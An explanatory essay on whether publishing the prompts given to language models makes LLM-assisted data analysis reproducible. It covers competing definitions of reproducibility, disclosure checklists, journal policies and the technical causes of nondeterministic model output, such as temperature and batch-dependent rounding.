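# Does publishing prompts make data analysis done with language models reproducible?

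## What is disclosed, and what "reproducible" can mean

Prompt disclosure means publishing the exact text that researchers gave a language model during a study, usually with the model's name and settings. Many journals already require authors to share their data and analysis code so that other people can check the published numbers. Large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, now write much of that code. They also sort survey answers into categories, and in some projects they carry out the whole analysis, from the raw file to the written conclusion. People give them instructions in ordinary sentences, and a number of researchers want authors to publish those instructions too. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, propose full disclosure of prompts "on par with code and data".

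Whether disclosure makes an analysis reproducible depends on what the model did in the study and what a second researcher is trying to repeat.

### From prompt to analysis

A language model is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on its weights, which are billions of adjustable numbers. Developers set the weights by training. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), they first expose the model to vast quantities of text and then refine it, for instance by rewarding good answers. When a user supplies a prompt, the model computes a probability for every possible next word (strictly a token, which may be only part of a word). The software picks one word, adds it to the text, and repeats the computation. The model generates English text and code in the same way, including code in Python and R, two languages common in data analysis.

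The software picks each word partly by chance, and a setting called temperature controls how much. In an invented example, the model has reached the line of a script that deals with missing values, where the choice of command can determine who stays in the dataset. It gives 60% to a command that drops incomplete records, 30% to one that fills the gaps with an average, and 10% to everything else. At temperature 1 the software draws with exactly those odds. At another temperature *T* it raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to sum to one, so at *T* = 0.5 the odds become roughly 78, 20 and 2%. At temperature zero it always takes the most likely word, but Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues (2025) point out in *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* that even this rarely guarantees identical output.

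The person typing may not see everything that goes into the model, because a request often comes with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions from the user or the provider. A model also differs from the product built around it. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT combines several models with a chat interface, content filters and web access, so "We used ChatGPT" doesn't specify which model or features were used.

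An agent is a language model that writes code, runs it, reads the results and continues without step-by-step instruction. A model alone returns text and stops, so extra software gives it tools, such as a Python session and a file editor, and feeds the result of each action back to it. After a few steps, most of the text the model is working from is output from earlier steps, and the researcher's prompt is a small part of it.

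### Three roles for the model

In an invented example, a researcher wants to know whether people who work from home more often are more satisfied with their jobs. The researcher asks 1,000 employed adults how many days a week they work from home, how satisfied they are with their job on a scale from 0 to 10, how old they are, what their income is and whether they work full time. At the end, they can write in a box what they would change about their work. Of the respondents, 120 leave the income question blank and 640 write something in the box.

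The model can write the code. The researcher describes the columns, requests an R script that cleans the file and estimates the relationship, adjusting for age and income, and then runs the script without further involvement from the model. Cui and Alexander (2026) studied this role with real records in *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*. They gave models twelve yearly files of public appointments in the Canadian province of New Brunswick and requested Python code to merge the files, identify reappointments and fit a regression, a standard way to estimate how one quantity moves with another. They wrote the instructions much as a manager might brief a junior analyst, leaving open how to sort the records, what to do with missing values and which records to count.

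The model can also produce part of the data. A program sends the model each of the 640 written answers with an instruction such as "Does this person complain about workload? Reply yes or no", and stores the replies in a new column. Every estimate that uses the column depends on those replies. Baltes and colleagues call this the annotator role, and distinguish closed coding, in which the model applies categories the researcher has already chosen, from open coding, in which the model proposes the categories. A model can also generate data outright. Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues, in *A Reporting Checklist for Large Language Models in Behavioural Science* (2026), mention proposals to simulate human judgements, which in the survey would mean adding made-up respondents.

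The model can also be the analyst. The researcher gives an agent the file and the question. The agent inspects the columns, decides how to handle the missing incomes and whether to use the written answers, fits one or more statistical models, and writes a report that ends with a verdict on whether the data support the hypothesis. Bertran and colleagues set up their AI analysts this way. Each one received a dataset, a hypothesis and an estimand (the exact quantity to estimate), and had at most 60 minutes or 250 messages to deliver code, a written report and a verdict.

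Real projects mix these roles. An agent working as analyst may write a script that calls a second model to label the 640 answers.

### What researchers have meant by "reproducible"

*Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (US National Academies, 2019) defines reproducibility, which it also calls "computational reproducibility", as getting consistent results from the same input data, computational steps, methods, code and conditions of analysis. It defines replicability as getting consistent results across several studies of the same question, each with its own data. The idea of reproducibility goes back to the geophysicist Jon Claerbout, who in the 1990s urged colleagues to share data and code on the assumption that the same methods applied to the same data would give the same results.

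Other fields have used the words differently, some with the meanings swapped. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the professional society of computer scientists, awards badges to papers whose results an outside team has confirmed. ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) defines a result as reproduced when a different team obtains it with the authors' own artifacts, meaning their code, data and other materials, and as replicated when the team uses artifacts it developed completely independently. Until May 2020 the ACM's definitions were the other way round, and it swapped them to match usage elsewhere. A "replicated" badge from 2019 therefore means what a "reproduced" badge means today.

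Even after the swap, the two schemes do not match exactly. Suppose a team writes its own script to analyze the same 1,000 survey responses. The National Academies would not call this a replication, because the data are not new, or a reproduction, because the code is. *Increasing Precision of Terms Related to Reproducibility and Replicability* (2025), from the Center for Open Science, a non-profit that promotes open research, calls this middle case robustness, meaning the same question and the same data with "justifiable alternative analyses". The Center conceded there that existing usage is "kind of a mess" and that some of its own "Reproducibility projects" had collected new data.

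Language models have added further meanings. Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025), in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance*, repeated published software-engineering studies that relied on OpenAI's models, and concluded that their own work fitted neither ACM term. It was not replication, because they had the original studies' materials, and it was not strictly reproduction, because those materials were imperfect and the models might have changed. They use the two words interchangeably, as do Baltes and colleagues. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) defines a result as reproducible if someone can obtain it again from the study's own data and documents, and tests this by having a model write new code. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026), which tests the models on questions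 about H5N1 bird flu, defines repeatability as consistency when the same prompt is repeated, and reproducibility as consistency across reworded versions of the question. "The model's analysis was reproducible" might therefore mean that the original code ran again, that new code produced the original number, or that a reworded question got a similar answer.

### Four targets

It helps to drop the contested word and name the things a second researcher might want.

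*Re-execution* is running a study's published code on its published data again. It involves a model only if the code calls one. The data editor of the American Economic Association, whose job includes this kind of check, says in the slides *Reproducibility in an AI World* that the code must run from beginning to end without error and should recreate every figure, table and number in the paper. Anyone with R can attempt this for the survey script. For the 640 labels, the outcome depends on whether the script loads the stored replies or sends the answers to the model again. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), a study of what language models report about themselves, explicitly separates these two cases. Anyone can recompute its tables offline from the stored measurements, without a model. Measuring again requires commercial models that change over time, so the stored measurements remain the reference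 for the published numbers. Successful re-execution shows that the code produces the published numbers, but it also reproduces any mistakes in the code.

*Regeneration* means giving the published prompt to a model again and seeing what analysis it produces. For the survey, it might return a script that fills in the 120 missing incomes where the original dropped those people. Researchers also have to choose what counts as the same result. Cui and Alexander compare numerical outputs and look for exact matches after rounding. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* scores the similarity of whole answers on a scale from 0 to 1. Bertran and colleagues look at estimates and the support rate, the share of runs concluding that the data support the hypothesis. These standards can disagree, since two scripts may differ in every line and produce the same estimate, or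 share nearly every line but differ in a choice that changes the estimate.

*Robustness* means that a finding survives other defensible analyses of the same data. It matters because of analytic flexibility, the freedom to choose among defensible ways of cleaning data, defining variables and fitting models. In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), Aczel, Szaszi, Clelland and many co-authors trace variation between analysts to ambiguous research questions, different ways of turning a concept into a variable, data preparation, the choice of model and undiscovered errors. Only the errors are faults. In the survey, the researcher could drop the people with no income figure, estimate their incomes, or leave income out of the analysis. Home working could be a number of days or a yes-or-no variable. Satisfaction could be the 0–10 score or a split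 between satisfied and dissatisfied. Part-time workers could be included or excluded. That makes 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 specifications, each a complete set of choices that yields one estimate, and a real dataset offers many more. To test robustness, researchers can run all the specifications they think reasonable (a multiverse analysis) or have independent analysts each answer the question in their own way (a many-analysts study).

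*Checkability* is the ability of an outsider to find out what the researchers did and to judge it. The National Academies' committee begins its questions about any scientific result with a similar one, whether the data and analysis are laid out clearly enough for someone to check them. An outsider can often check work that nobody could repeat. Baltes and colleagues compare the record of a session with a model to the transcript of a research interview. The interviewee might answer differently two months later, but readers can still compare the researcher's conclusions with what the person said that day. Readers of a written report can't check a silent decision, which is a choice made in the code but not mentioned in the report. If the survey article gives its result for "employed adults" without mentioning that the script removed 120 of them, nobody who reads only the article will find out.

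### What a researcher can publish

Prompts are one item among several, and the items record different things.

| Item | What it records |
|---|---|
| Prompt | The exact text given to the model; for the survey labels, the fixed instruction plus the 640 answers inserted into it |
| System prompt | The standing instructions that the user or the provider set in advance |
| Model snapshot | The dated, fixed version of the model, such as gpt-4o-2024-05-13; an alias such as gpt-4o can point to different versions over time |
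| Settings | Temperature, limits on length, and the seed, a number meant to make the random draws repeat |
| Code | The script that produced the published numbers, with the versions of the software it needs |
| Data | The file that went into the analysis, and the cleaned file behind the estimates |
| Raw model outputs | The model's replies before anyone corrected, reformatted or discarded them |
| Transcript | The whole session in order: prompts, replies, code run, outputs and corrections |
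| Number of runs | How many times the researchers ran the prompt, including runs that the article leaves out |

The *GUIDE-LLM checklist*, which Feuerriegel and colleagues developed for behavioural science, includes among its core items the exact prompts, any system-wide instructions, the model version, the date of access and the number of runs. It also covers whether the session retained earlier exchanges, because these stay in the model's input and make the actual prompt longer than the published one. Baltes and colleagues require publication of all prompts, except confidential material, and generally recommend full session records. For agents, they add the available tools and any configuration files, which steer an agent much as a system prompt does.

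Researchers don't control some of these items. Some companies keep their system prompts private, and a commercial agent may show its final reply without the commands that led to it. OpenAI supplies a "system fingerprint", a code that changes when the configuration behind the service changes, but users can't use it to return to the earlier configuration. By contrast, anyone can download, store and run the parameters of an open-weight model. The researcher can also publish a checksum, a short string computed from the model file, so that readers can confirm they have the same file.

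## Four views on publishing prompts

Publishing every item in that table takes work, and researchers disagree about which are worth the effort. Some want authors to treat the prompt like code. Others think the code, or a written account of the analysis, makes the prompt redundant. Some doubt that a prompt is much use when a company controls the model, and some think researchers shouldn't look for a single repeatable result at all. Several of the people below hold two of these views. Bertran and colleagues, for instance, want authors to publish their prompts and to report many analyses instead of one.

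### Publish the prompt like code and data

Bertran and colleagues gave AI analysts the same data and question but worded the request in five ways. One version described the hypothesis as implausible. The most extreme encouraged the analyst to p-hack, which means trying analyses until one gives the wanted result. The verdicts changed with the wording. Bertran and colleagues argue that researchers do something similar when they ask a coding assistant for help. In the home-working survey, "estimate how satisfaction varies with days at home" and "find the model that best shows the benefit of working from home" could both return an R script with a regression that adjusts for age and income. A reader of the script can't tell which request produced it. Bertran and colleagues therefore count the exact prompts as "part of the methodological specification".

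They limit their claim by noting that describing a hypothesis as plausible changed the conclusions only a little, while explicit encouragement to find support changed them a lot. The argument is therefore strongest for the prompts that researchers would least like to publish, and a journal can't easily tell whether an author has submitted all of them. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) report in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* that a stated belief alone is enough to make conclusions diverge, which would extend the argument to ordinary prompts.

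Publishing the instructions is useful even if readers trust the analysts. When a study documents its specification, other people can give it to many AI analysts, leave everything else open, and see how much the results vary. Wide variation means the specification left out choices that matter, such as how to treat outliers or compute standard errors. Bertran and colleagues tried this with one team's specification from a well-known many-analysts study of red cards in soccer, and the AI estimates clustered around the team's own. A published prompt could be tested the same way.

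The software-engineering guidelines by Baltes and colleagues, a group of 22 researchers, start from the replication package, the bundle of files that lets others repeat a study. It traditionally holds source code and data, which made sense when people wrote the code. When a model generates the code from prompts and context files (standing notes that an agent reads about a project), Baltes and colleagues think reporting must move to that earlier step. They also think paraphrasing a prompt isn't enough. They cite work in which formatting alone shifted a model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points, and they advise authors to report how they marked off code snippets and whether they preserved the white space.

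The guidelines are stricter about prompts than about transcripts, even though Baltes and colleagues write that verifying a conclusion depends as much on the record of what the model did as on the design of the system. The guidelines seem to be more lenient about transcripts because sessions can contain confidential material and researchers can't always see everything a commercial agent did.

They also ask little of a published prompt. Reviewers should consider whether a new team could "*use* (not reproduce) exactly the same prompts in exactly the same way". Meeting this standard ensures the same input but not the same output. Reviewers should not expect authors to justify each word, because people develop prompts by trial and error. If the early versions are gone, a summary of how the prompt evolved is enough, though Baltes and colleagues suggest keeping a changelog that gives the reason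 for each revision.

Baltes and colleagues contrast their rules with those of Navarro and colleagues, who wrote guidelines for research on how people interact with computers. Navarro and colleagues consider the time, cost and page limits that authors face, and would have them publish a prompt depending on how central it is to the paper's claims. This could spare authors from publishing hundreds of messages from an agent session, many of them some form of "try again". But the author decides which prompts are central, and "try again" after an unwelcome result may be the most informative message in the file. A proposal in *Should neuroscientists vibe code?*, an article in The Transmitter on letting models write research code, would include such messages because it calls for "detailed logs of prompts, model versions and iteration cycles", which comes close to a full transcript.

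### Publish the code, or a workflow that stands in for it

Suppose the researcher with the home-working survey typed "clean the file and estimate the relationship, adjusting for age and income", and the model returned a script that drops the 120 people with no income figure. The decision to drop them is in the script but not in the prompt. Anyone who reruns the script gets the published number, whatever the researcher typed. On this view the prompt is useful while the script is being written and of no interest afterwards. Similarly, a professor who emails an assistant to ask for a regression doesn't publish the email, and journals have never wanted it, though they do want the assistant's code.

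*An Analyst-Inspector Framework for Evaluating Reproducibility of LLMs in Data Science* (Zeng, Jin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a written workflow for the many readers who can't or won't read code. A model acting as analyst writes its steps in words, then writes the code that carries them out. A different model, the inspector, receives the workflow and very little else (the names of the data files, for example) and writes its own code. If both programs give the same result, the workflow counts as reproducible, even if their code is completely different. If they don't, the analyst has to revise. A human then judges whether the workflow is sound without reading the code.

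Zeng and colleagues express the idea with probabilities. Write D for the task, which includes the data, the background and the question. W is the workflow and C is the code. They require that

f_A(C | D, W) = f_I(C | W)

The left side is the probability that the analyst writes a given piece of code when it has both the task and the workflow. The right side is the probability that the inspector writes it from the workflow alone. If the two are equal, knowing D doesn't help predict the code once W is known. Most of what a researcher types into a prompt belongs to D, so a good enough workflow would make the prompt redundant. This conclusion about prompts extends their argument, which is only about workflows.

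Their test is weaker than the equation. One match shows that the inspector can reach the same result, but not how often it would. The inspector might also fill a gap in the same way as the analyst did. R's regression command leaves out incomplete records by default, so a workflow with the step "regress satisfaction on days at home, age and income" could pass inspection without mentioning the 120 missing people, because both programs would drop them. Zeng and colleagues use a separate inspector to expose assumptions peculiar to one model, but a software default is common to all of them. The first version of the study used a single inspector, GPT-4o. The published version, *AIRepr* (2025), covers 15 pairings of analyst and inspector, which makes the findings less dependent on that one model but doesn't remove the problem of shared defaults.

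Lars Vilhuber, the American Economic Association's data editor, comes closest to this position among people who check other researchers' code professionally. In *Curation and Reproducibility in an Artificial Intelligence World*, he argues that the difficulties language models bring "are not new". Economists already rely on costly commercial software, on confidential data that others must travel to see, and on online services whose contents change. Those who call a model through an API (a connection that lets a program send requests to an outside service) mostly use it to collect or label data, and they can store the replies like any other file.

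He worries about ordinary failures. In his slides, *Reproducibility in an AI World*, he counts 8,280 replication packages from about 20 leading economics journals, of which 2,594 have a master script that runs all the others in order. He also describes trying to run a 2023 package that queried OpenAI's models. It broke several times before he got any answer from a model. He had to type in his access key by hand, and once he had fixed that, the script called a function that newer versions of OpenAI's software library no longer support. If two thirds of packages lack a master script, prompts look like a low priority.

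Vilhuber nevertheless wants researchers to publish their prompts. He counts "prompts, intermediate responses, and processing scripts" as part of complete code, and adds that small changes in a prompt's wording can substantially alter the model's output. This fits a package whose script sends a prompt to a model each time it runs, because the prompt is then part of the program. It fits less well when a researcher typed a request into a chat window and kept the resulting script, because nothing in the package then calls a model.

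The claim that authors may leave such prompts out therefore goes further than either Zeng and colleagues or Vilhuber do. The best argument for it is that the code turns the data into the paper's reported number, and a reader can follow every step, while the prompt only records what somebody hoped would happen. The prompt could even mislead a reader who learns that the researcher asked the model to fill in missing incomes and doesn't notice that the code dropped those people. The article in The Transmitter favours logging prompts, but it also proposes that every line of code should have a specific person who can defend its logic, which supports the case for leaving prompts out. If such a person exists, it hardly matters whether the line came from a model, a colleague or a textbook.

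### Use models that other people can run

To reproduce an analysis, a second researcher needs the model as well as the prompt, and nobody outside a company can store a copy of a model whose weights the company keeps on its own servers. McLoughlin, Palmer and colleagues (2026) make this argument to psychologists in *Proprietary LLMs impede scientific transparency and reproducibility*. They expect language models to transform psychological research and think the risk comes from models that companies own and control. They recommend "prioritizing open models and standardizing reporting practices".

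*Research-grade AI*, from the Berkeley Initiative for Transparency in the Social Sciences, warns that a company may retire a commercial model, after which other scientists can't repeat the work. *The invisible orchestrator*, a post on the blog Elephant in the Lab, goes further. It argues that a label such as GPT-4o refers to "a fluid service, not a static product" and that a methods section is out of date on the day it appears. The post makes the same complaint about NVivo and MAXQDA, programs that researchers use to sort interviews and other texts. Both now pass some of the work to outside companies' models, so a researcher who never wrote a prompt may still depend on those models.

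The blog's version of the claim is too strong for a study that used a dated snapshot, because the snapshot stays available under its name until the provider withdraws it. But the claim has some support, since Baltes and colleagues also warn that commercial models change in ways their version identifiers don't capture.

Open-weight models remove much of this uncertainty. Baltes and colleagues give the example of Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer. If researchers publish the model's name, a tag that identifies the exact compressed version, and a checksum, anyone with suitable hardware can start the same model with one command, and the supplementary files "can become a true replication package". *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026) advises readers in its subtitle to "Start Small, Start Open, and Validate". A small model is easier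 for the next researcher to store and run. Stoltz and colleagues observe that people choosing a model tend to favour benchmarks, the public tests on which developers compare their models. Their own criteria also include reliability, reproducibility and replicability.

Downloadable models have drawbacks. Vilhuber points out that they often lag behind the "latest and greatest", so researchers have to trade reproducibility against the quality of their results. The files are also often too large for academic repositories, and he judges that Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, has only a weak commitment to preserving them. Running a big model can require expensive graphics cards that poorer departments can't afford. Even a stored copy doesn't guarantee the same answer each time. Baltes and colleagues add that the makers of many "open" models don't release their training data.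 As a compromise, their guidelines allow researchers to use a commercial model but recommend also running an open one for comparison.

A prompt to a closed model still has some value. McLoughlin and Crockett, who wrote the Nature Reviews Psychology article with two others, also worked on the GUIDE-LLM checklist, which calls for exact prompts whatever the model. If a company withdraws the model, readers lose only the ability to send the prompt again. They can still learn from it that the researcher asked for a specification in which the benefit of home working was significant.

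### Report the spread of results

Cui and Alexander contrast data analysis with software engineering, where programmers often score a coding model by whether at least one of several attempts passes a set of tests, a measure called pass@k. One success is enough there because the tests show which attempt works. Data analysis has no such test. Nobody knows the true relationship between home working and satisfaction, so a researcher who runs a prompt ten times and keeps one script has chosen a result. Cui and Alexander conclude that a single analysis by a language model is "insufficient". They want repeated independent runs, with models from at least two providers, to be standard practice, and they want authors to show the variation whenever the aim is to draw an inference. If the aim is prediction, it may be better to combine the runs.

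Cui and Alexander grant that a more detailed prompt might have narrowed the differences in their own experiment, where models sorted records and handled missing values in different ways. But they see vague prompts as normal, because data analysis is "an interactive process of learning from data". The researcher in the survey example can't write instructions for the 120 missing incomes before opening the file and finding them. Cui and Alexander leave it to later work to find out how much a more specific prompt would help.

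Miao and colleagues worry mainly about selection. An analysis can use standard methods, sensible controls and reproducible code even if somebody picked it out of a hundred for its answer. Re-running the code won't reveal this, and neither will a careful referee, because both check only the analysis in the paper. This is the most serious objection to relying on the code alone, and it also applies to a published prompt if the authors don't mention the other runs.

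Miao and colleagues propose to judge a result by its place among the analyses that could have produced one. They start by splitting the variance of an estimate into two parts. If D is the data and M the method of analysis, then

Var(estimate) = E_M[Var_D(estimate | M)] + Var_M(E_D[estimate | M])

The first part is the variation from drawing a new sample and analyzing it the same way, averaged over methods. Ordinary standard errors and p-values account for it. The second part is the variation between methods, which a conventional confidence interval leaves out.

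Their measure of the second part is the m-value. A p-value holds the analysis fixed and considers other data that might have turned up, while an m-value holds the data fixed and considers other analyses. Let t₀ be the reported result, T the result of an analysis drawn at random from the sound ones that a researcher might have chosen, and Π the distribution from which it comes. Then

m = 2 × min{ Pr(T ≤ t₀), Pr(T ≥ t₀) }

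The home-working survey had 24 specifications. If all are sound and equally likely, and the paper reports the largest of the 24 estimates, then one specification in 24 gives an estimate at least that large, so m = 2 × 1/24, or about 0.08. An estimate from the middle of the range would have an m-value near 1. If researchers reported analyses picked at random from Π, the m-values would be spread evenly between 0 and 1, so an excess of small m-values suggests that researchers have been reporting extreme estimates.

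Nobody has a list of all the sound analyses of a real dataset, so Miao and colleagues approximate one with a procedure they call Agentic Bootstrap. A language model writes short descriptions of researchers with opposing beliefs, plus a neutral one. Several agents take on each role, and each agent tries about a hundred specifications and logs all of them, including those it would never have reported. Other models then repair or reject analyses with serious errors, and the remaining analyses serve as the approximation of Π. For a question about immigration and support for the welfare state, the procedure cost about $100, while answering it with human analysts had taken dozens of research teams.

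A small m-value shows that a result is unusual among the analyses considered, not that it's wrong. If most specifications in the pool leave out an important variable, the few that include it would get small m-values even though they are the better analyses. Screening for serious errors helps only if the reviewing model recognizes the omission.

Miao and colleagues acknowledge that the m-value also varies with the software, the personas and the prompts, and that repeating the procedure may give a somewhat different number. To make an m-value reproducible, researchers have to fix and report the protocol, and even then later model updates will limit exact repetition. So a researcher who reports a distribution instead of a single result still has to publish the prompts, because they determine which analyses enter the distribution.

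### What journals ask for in 2026

Journals have mostly asked the simpler question of whether authors used AI. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Code Plagiarism and AI Create New Challenges for Publishing Integrity* (2025) describes how the Committee on Publication Ethics and the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors responded in 2023 to the use of AI in writing papers. For research software, according to the post, "no authoritative organization or initiative has adopted a serious position".

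The gap is clear in economics, where the rules on code are strict. The American Economic Association's *Data and Code Availability Policy* (February 2026 version) requires authors to deposit every program that builds the analysis data from the raw data and every program that produces results, with instructions for running them. The data editor runs reproducibility checks before the journal accepts the paper. The policy doesn't mention AI or prompts. A separate document, the American Economic Review's *Editorial Policy*, requires authors who used AI "in the preparation of the manuscript, including drafting or editing text", to describe this briefly when they submit. One stated purpose is to help the editors understand how authors are using such tools. The Journal of Economic Perspectives, another of the association's journals, has the same wording.

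Together, these rules treat prompts differently depending on how they are used. If a script sends 640 survey answers to a model with an instruction to label them, the instruction is part of the script and the authors must deposit it. If an economist asks an agent to do the whole analysis, the agent's code goes into the package, but the conversation that produced it is not a program and not obviously part of preparing the manuscript. An author could apparently comply by depositing the code and adding a sentence to the submission form. Vilhuber, who enforces the data policy, recommends that authors save more than it requires.

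The Academy of Management's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* allows authors to use AI for spelling, grammar, and data collection or analysis, and requires them to disclose any use in the cover letter and the acknowledgements. Baltes and colleagues prefer disclosure in the methods section, because readers easily miss acknowledgements and journals often remove them when they hide authors' names from reviewers. They report that the Association for Computing Machinery's 2026 authorship policy requires the methods section to describe AI used in the research itself, including AI-generated code, datasets and figures that support the conclusions, but exempts AI that only helped with the writing. By contrast, the use of AI named in the American Economic Review's rule is writing.

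Baltes and colleagues, in their guidelines for software engineering, and Feuerriegel and colleagues, in the 14-item GUIDE-LLM checklist for behavioural science, ask researchers to report their actual prompts. According to LMU's *We introduce GUIDE-LLM*, 80 experts shaped the checklist through a two-round Delphi process, in which panellists give their judgements, see a summary of the group's answers and then respond again. The checklist is therefore a considered consensus, but authors have to follow it only if a journal or a reviewer insists. Baltes and colleagues advise reviewers to treat missing prompts as a reason for minor revision unless so much is missing that they can't assess the study. They also cite evidence that disclosing AI use can make readers trust authors less, which gives authors a reason to wait until someone asks for their prompts.

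### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement rests on questions that researchers can investigate.

1. Does the same prompt give the same analysis again? If it nearly always did, a published prompt would work much like code, and there would be little point in running it ten times.
2. Does the model survive long enough for anyone to try? The case for open-weight models depends on how quickly companies change or withdraw the closed ones, and on whether anybody keeps the open ones.
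3. Does the prompt add anything to the code? If the code and data are public and run correctly, the prompt has to tell readers something they can't find there, such as what the researcher was hoping to see.
4. Does disclosure limit selective reporting? A researcher who tried forty prompts can publish the one that worked, and the package will look complete.
5. Can an outsider check the work? Zeng and colleagues expect a person to judge an analysis from a written workflow. Miao and colleagues think that even a sound-looking report can conceal how its authors arrived at it.

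## Does the same prompt give the same analysis twice?

A language model usually returns different text when it gets the same prompt twice. Whether the analysis differs too depends largely on how much the prompt leaves open. When Cui and Alexander repeated one data analysis hundreds of times, the estimates varied a good deal, but most runs led to the same conclusion. Part of this variation comes from the random draw that picks each word, which researchers can sometimes switch off. Some variation remains even then, because the provider's computers round numbers differently depending on how many other people are using them.

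### Random draws

In the invented survey script, the model assigned a 60% probability to a command that drops the 120 people with no income figure and 30% to one that fills the gaps with an average. At temperature 1, two separate runs would both drop those people with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and both fill the gaps with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so they would agree on this line less than half the time. At temperature 0.5, they would agree about 65% of the time.

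The difference then spreads, because the model computes each word from all the words before it. If a script drops 120 people, the rest of the script will analyze the remaining 880, and the written report will describe those 880. The effect is larger with an agent, because the output of the first script becomes part of the input for everything the agent does next.

Researchers can try to repeat the draws by fixing the seed, but this works only if the probabilities are also exactly the same. Suppose the software drops the 120 people whenever the draw falls below the probability of that command, and the draw is 0.59999. If the probability is 0.60000 in the first run and 0.59998 in the second, the first script drops the 120 people and the second fills in the gaps instead. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) compares the probabilities that the same models produce on different chips and in different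 serving conditions. Probabilities close to 0 or 1 hardly move, but those between 0.2 and 0.8, the range that includes an open choice such as 60/30, vary noticeably.

The simplest remedy is temperature zero, which removes the random draw, but several companies no longer let users set the temperature on their newer models. According to *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a study of models taking a graduate economics exam, OpenAI's service returns an error if a request to one of its reasoning models (models that write out long working before they answer) sets a temperature. DeepSeek's reasoning model accepts the setting but ignores it. Google's models also ignore it from Gemini 3.6 Flash onward, according to company documentation cited in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026). Anthropic's main API returns an error for any setting except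 1.0 on models newer than Claude Opus 4.6, according to the programming site Real Python. An author can therefore write "temperature = 0" in a methods section in good faith when the setting had no effect.

### Why temperature zero is not enough

Computers store most of the numbers in a language model with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of addition can change the total. For example, a computer that keeps three digits adds 4 to 1,000 and rounds 1,004 to 1,000. Adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 = 1,008 rounds to 1,010. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 research post from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, reports 102 different totals from adding the same eight numbers in shuffled orders. The exact total is zero.

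A language model does a huge number of such additions for every word. Graphics chips (GPUs) split the work among many cores that may finish in an unpredictable order, but Thinking Machines Lab found that this common explanation for the variation is incomplete. It ran the same large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on one GPU and got identical results, and it argues that the routines involved in generating text normally add in a fixed order when given the same input.

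Even when the prompt is the same, the input to the server's numerical routines usually isn't, because the server processes requests from several users together in a batch. The routines decide how to divide up their sums partly by the size of the batch. To add 1,000 numbers, a routine might give 250 to each of four cores and then add the four subtotals. With a different batch, it might use another number of cores, and the rounding comes out slightly differently. The server would return the same answers if it received exactly the same set of requests again, but a researcher can't see or control how many other people are sending requests, so the answers vary for no visible reason.

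These errors are tiny and change a word only when two candidates are almost tied. In *BlockLock*, Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) found an example in a reply from the open-weight model Qwen3-8B. At the 280th token, one candidate's score moved from 24.625 to 24.5, which put another candidate ahead, and the replies diverged from there. They had sent one request at a time, so batch size wasn't responsible. The cause was one of the chip maker's routines, and when they switched it off, repeated runs matched exactly. So the company's claim about fixed order doesn't hold for every setup, although batch size may still explain most of what users see.

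Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The replies, each 1,000 tokens long, included 80 different texts, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 continued by saying that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 that he was born in "New York City". The 992 replies must account for at least 72 of the 80 texts, so most of the differences arose later.

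Longer output gives more chances for a tie to flip. If, for illustration, each token had a 1 in 10,000 chance of changing, a 1,000-token reply would be unchanged about 90% of the time and a 20,000-token session about 14% of the time. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the problem is especially severe in reasoning models, where a small early difference can lead to a different line of argument and a different answer. It also reports that the number and type of chips affect the output, as does the batch size.

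Replies can differ in wording and still give the same answer. When Qi and colleagues changed only the other requests in the batch, pairs of replies matched word for word about 53% of the time under ordinary batching. Yet in a set of 188 requests that required the model to write a function call (an instruction to another program), only two calls changed. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, found that changing only the load on a server altered a model's answers to 33 of 1,319 school maths problems, or 2.5%. Both sets of tasks are short and tightly specified, and neither involves a choice like the one about missing incomes, so answers could change more often in a full data analysis.

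### What it would take to get the same text

Thinking Machines Lab replaced the routines with versions that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. With these, all 1,000 Feynman replies were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, a server took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short replies normally, 55 with the first version of the fix, and 42 after an improvement.

Other developers have since reduced the slowdown. Later that month, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) described a deterministic mode for SGLang, an open-source program that runs models on servers. It reported a slowdown of about 34%, compared with 61.5% for the earlier fix. The slowdown can still be large when only some users want repeatable output. In a test in *LLM-42* (2026), the output of a server handling eleven requests at once fell by 56% when one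 of them required determinism, because the whole batch had to use the slower routines.

Several 2026 designs avoid these routines for most of the work. *LLM-42* runs the model at full speed, checks the result and redoes any part that differs from the reference. *CoRun* processes each prompt separately, then generates the replies in batches of a fixed size. Qi and colleagues pad the batch so that the protected request always has the same shape and position. In their main tests, this took less than 1% longer than ordinary batching. Xin and colleagues keep the fast routines but stop the server from switching between them as the batch changes. Their system took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as a standard server, while the deterministic modes built into SGLang and a similar program, vLLM, took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long.

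The guarantee from Qi and colleagues holds only for a single deployment, with fixed hardware, software versions, numerical precision and batch size. Another researcher with a different graphics card is not guaranteed to get the same text. To make an analysis repeatable word for word, researchers would have to publish the server's configuration along with the prompt, and use a model that other people can run.

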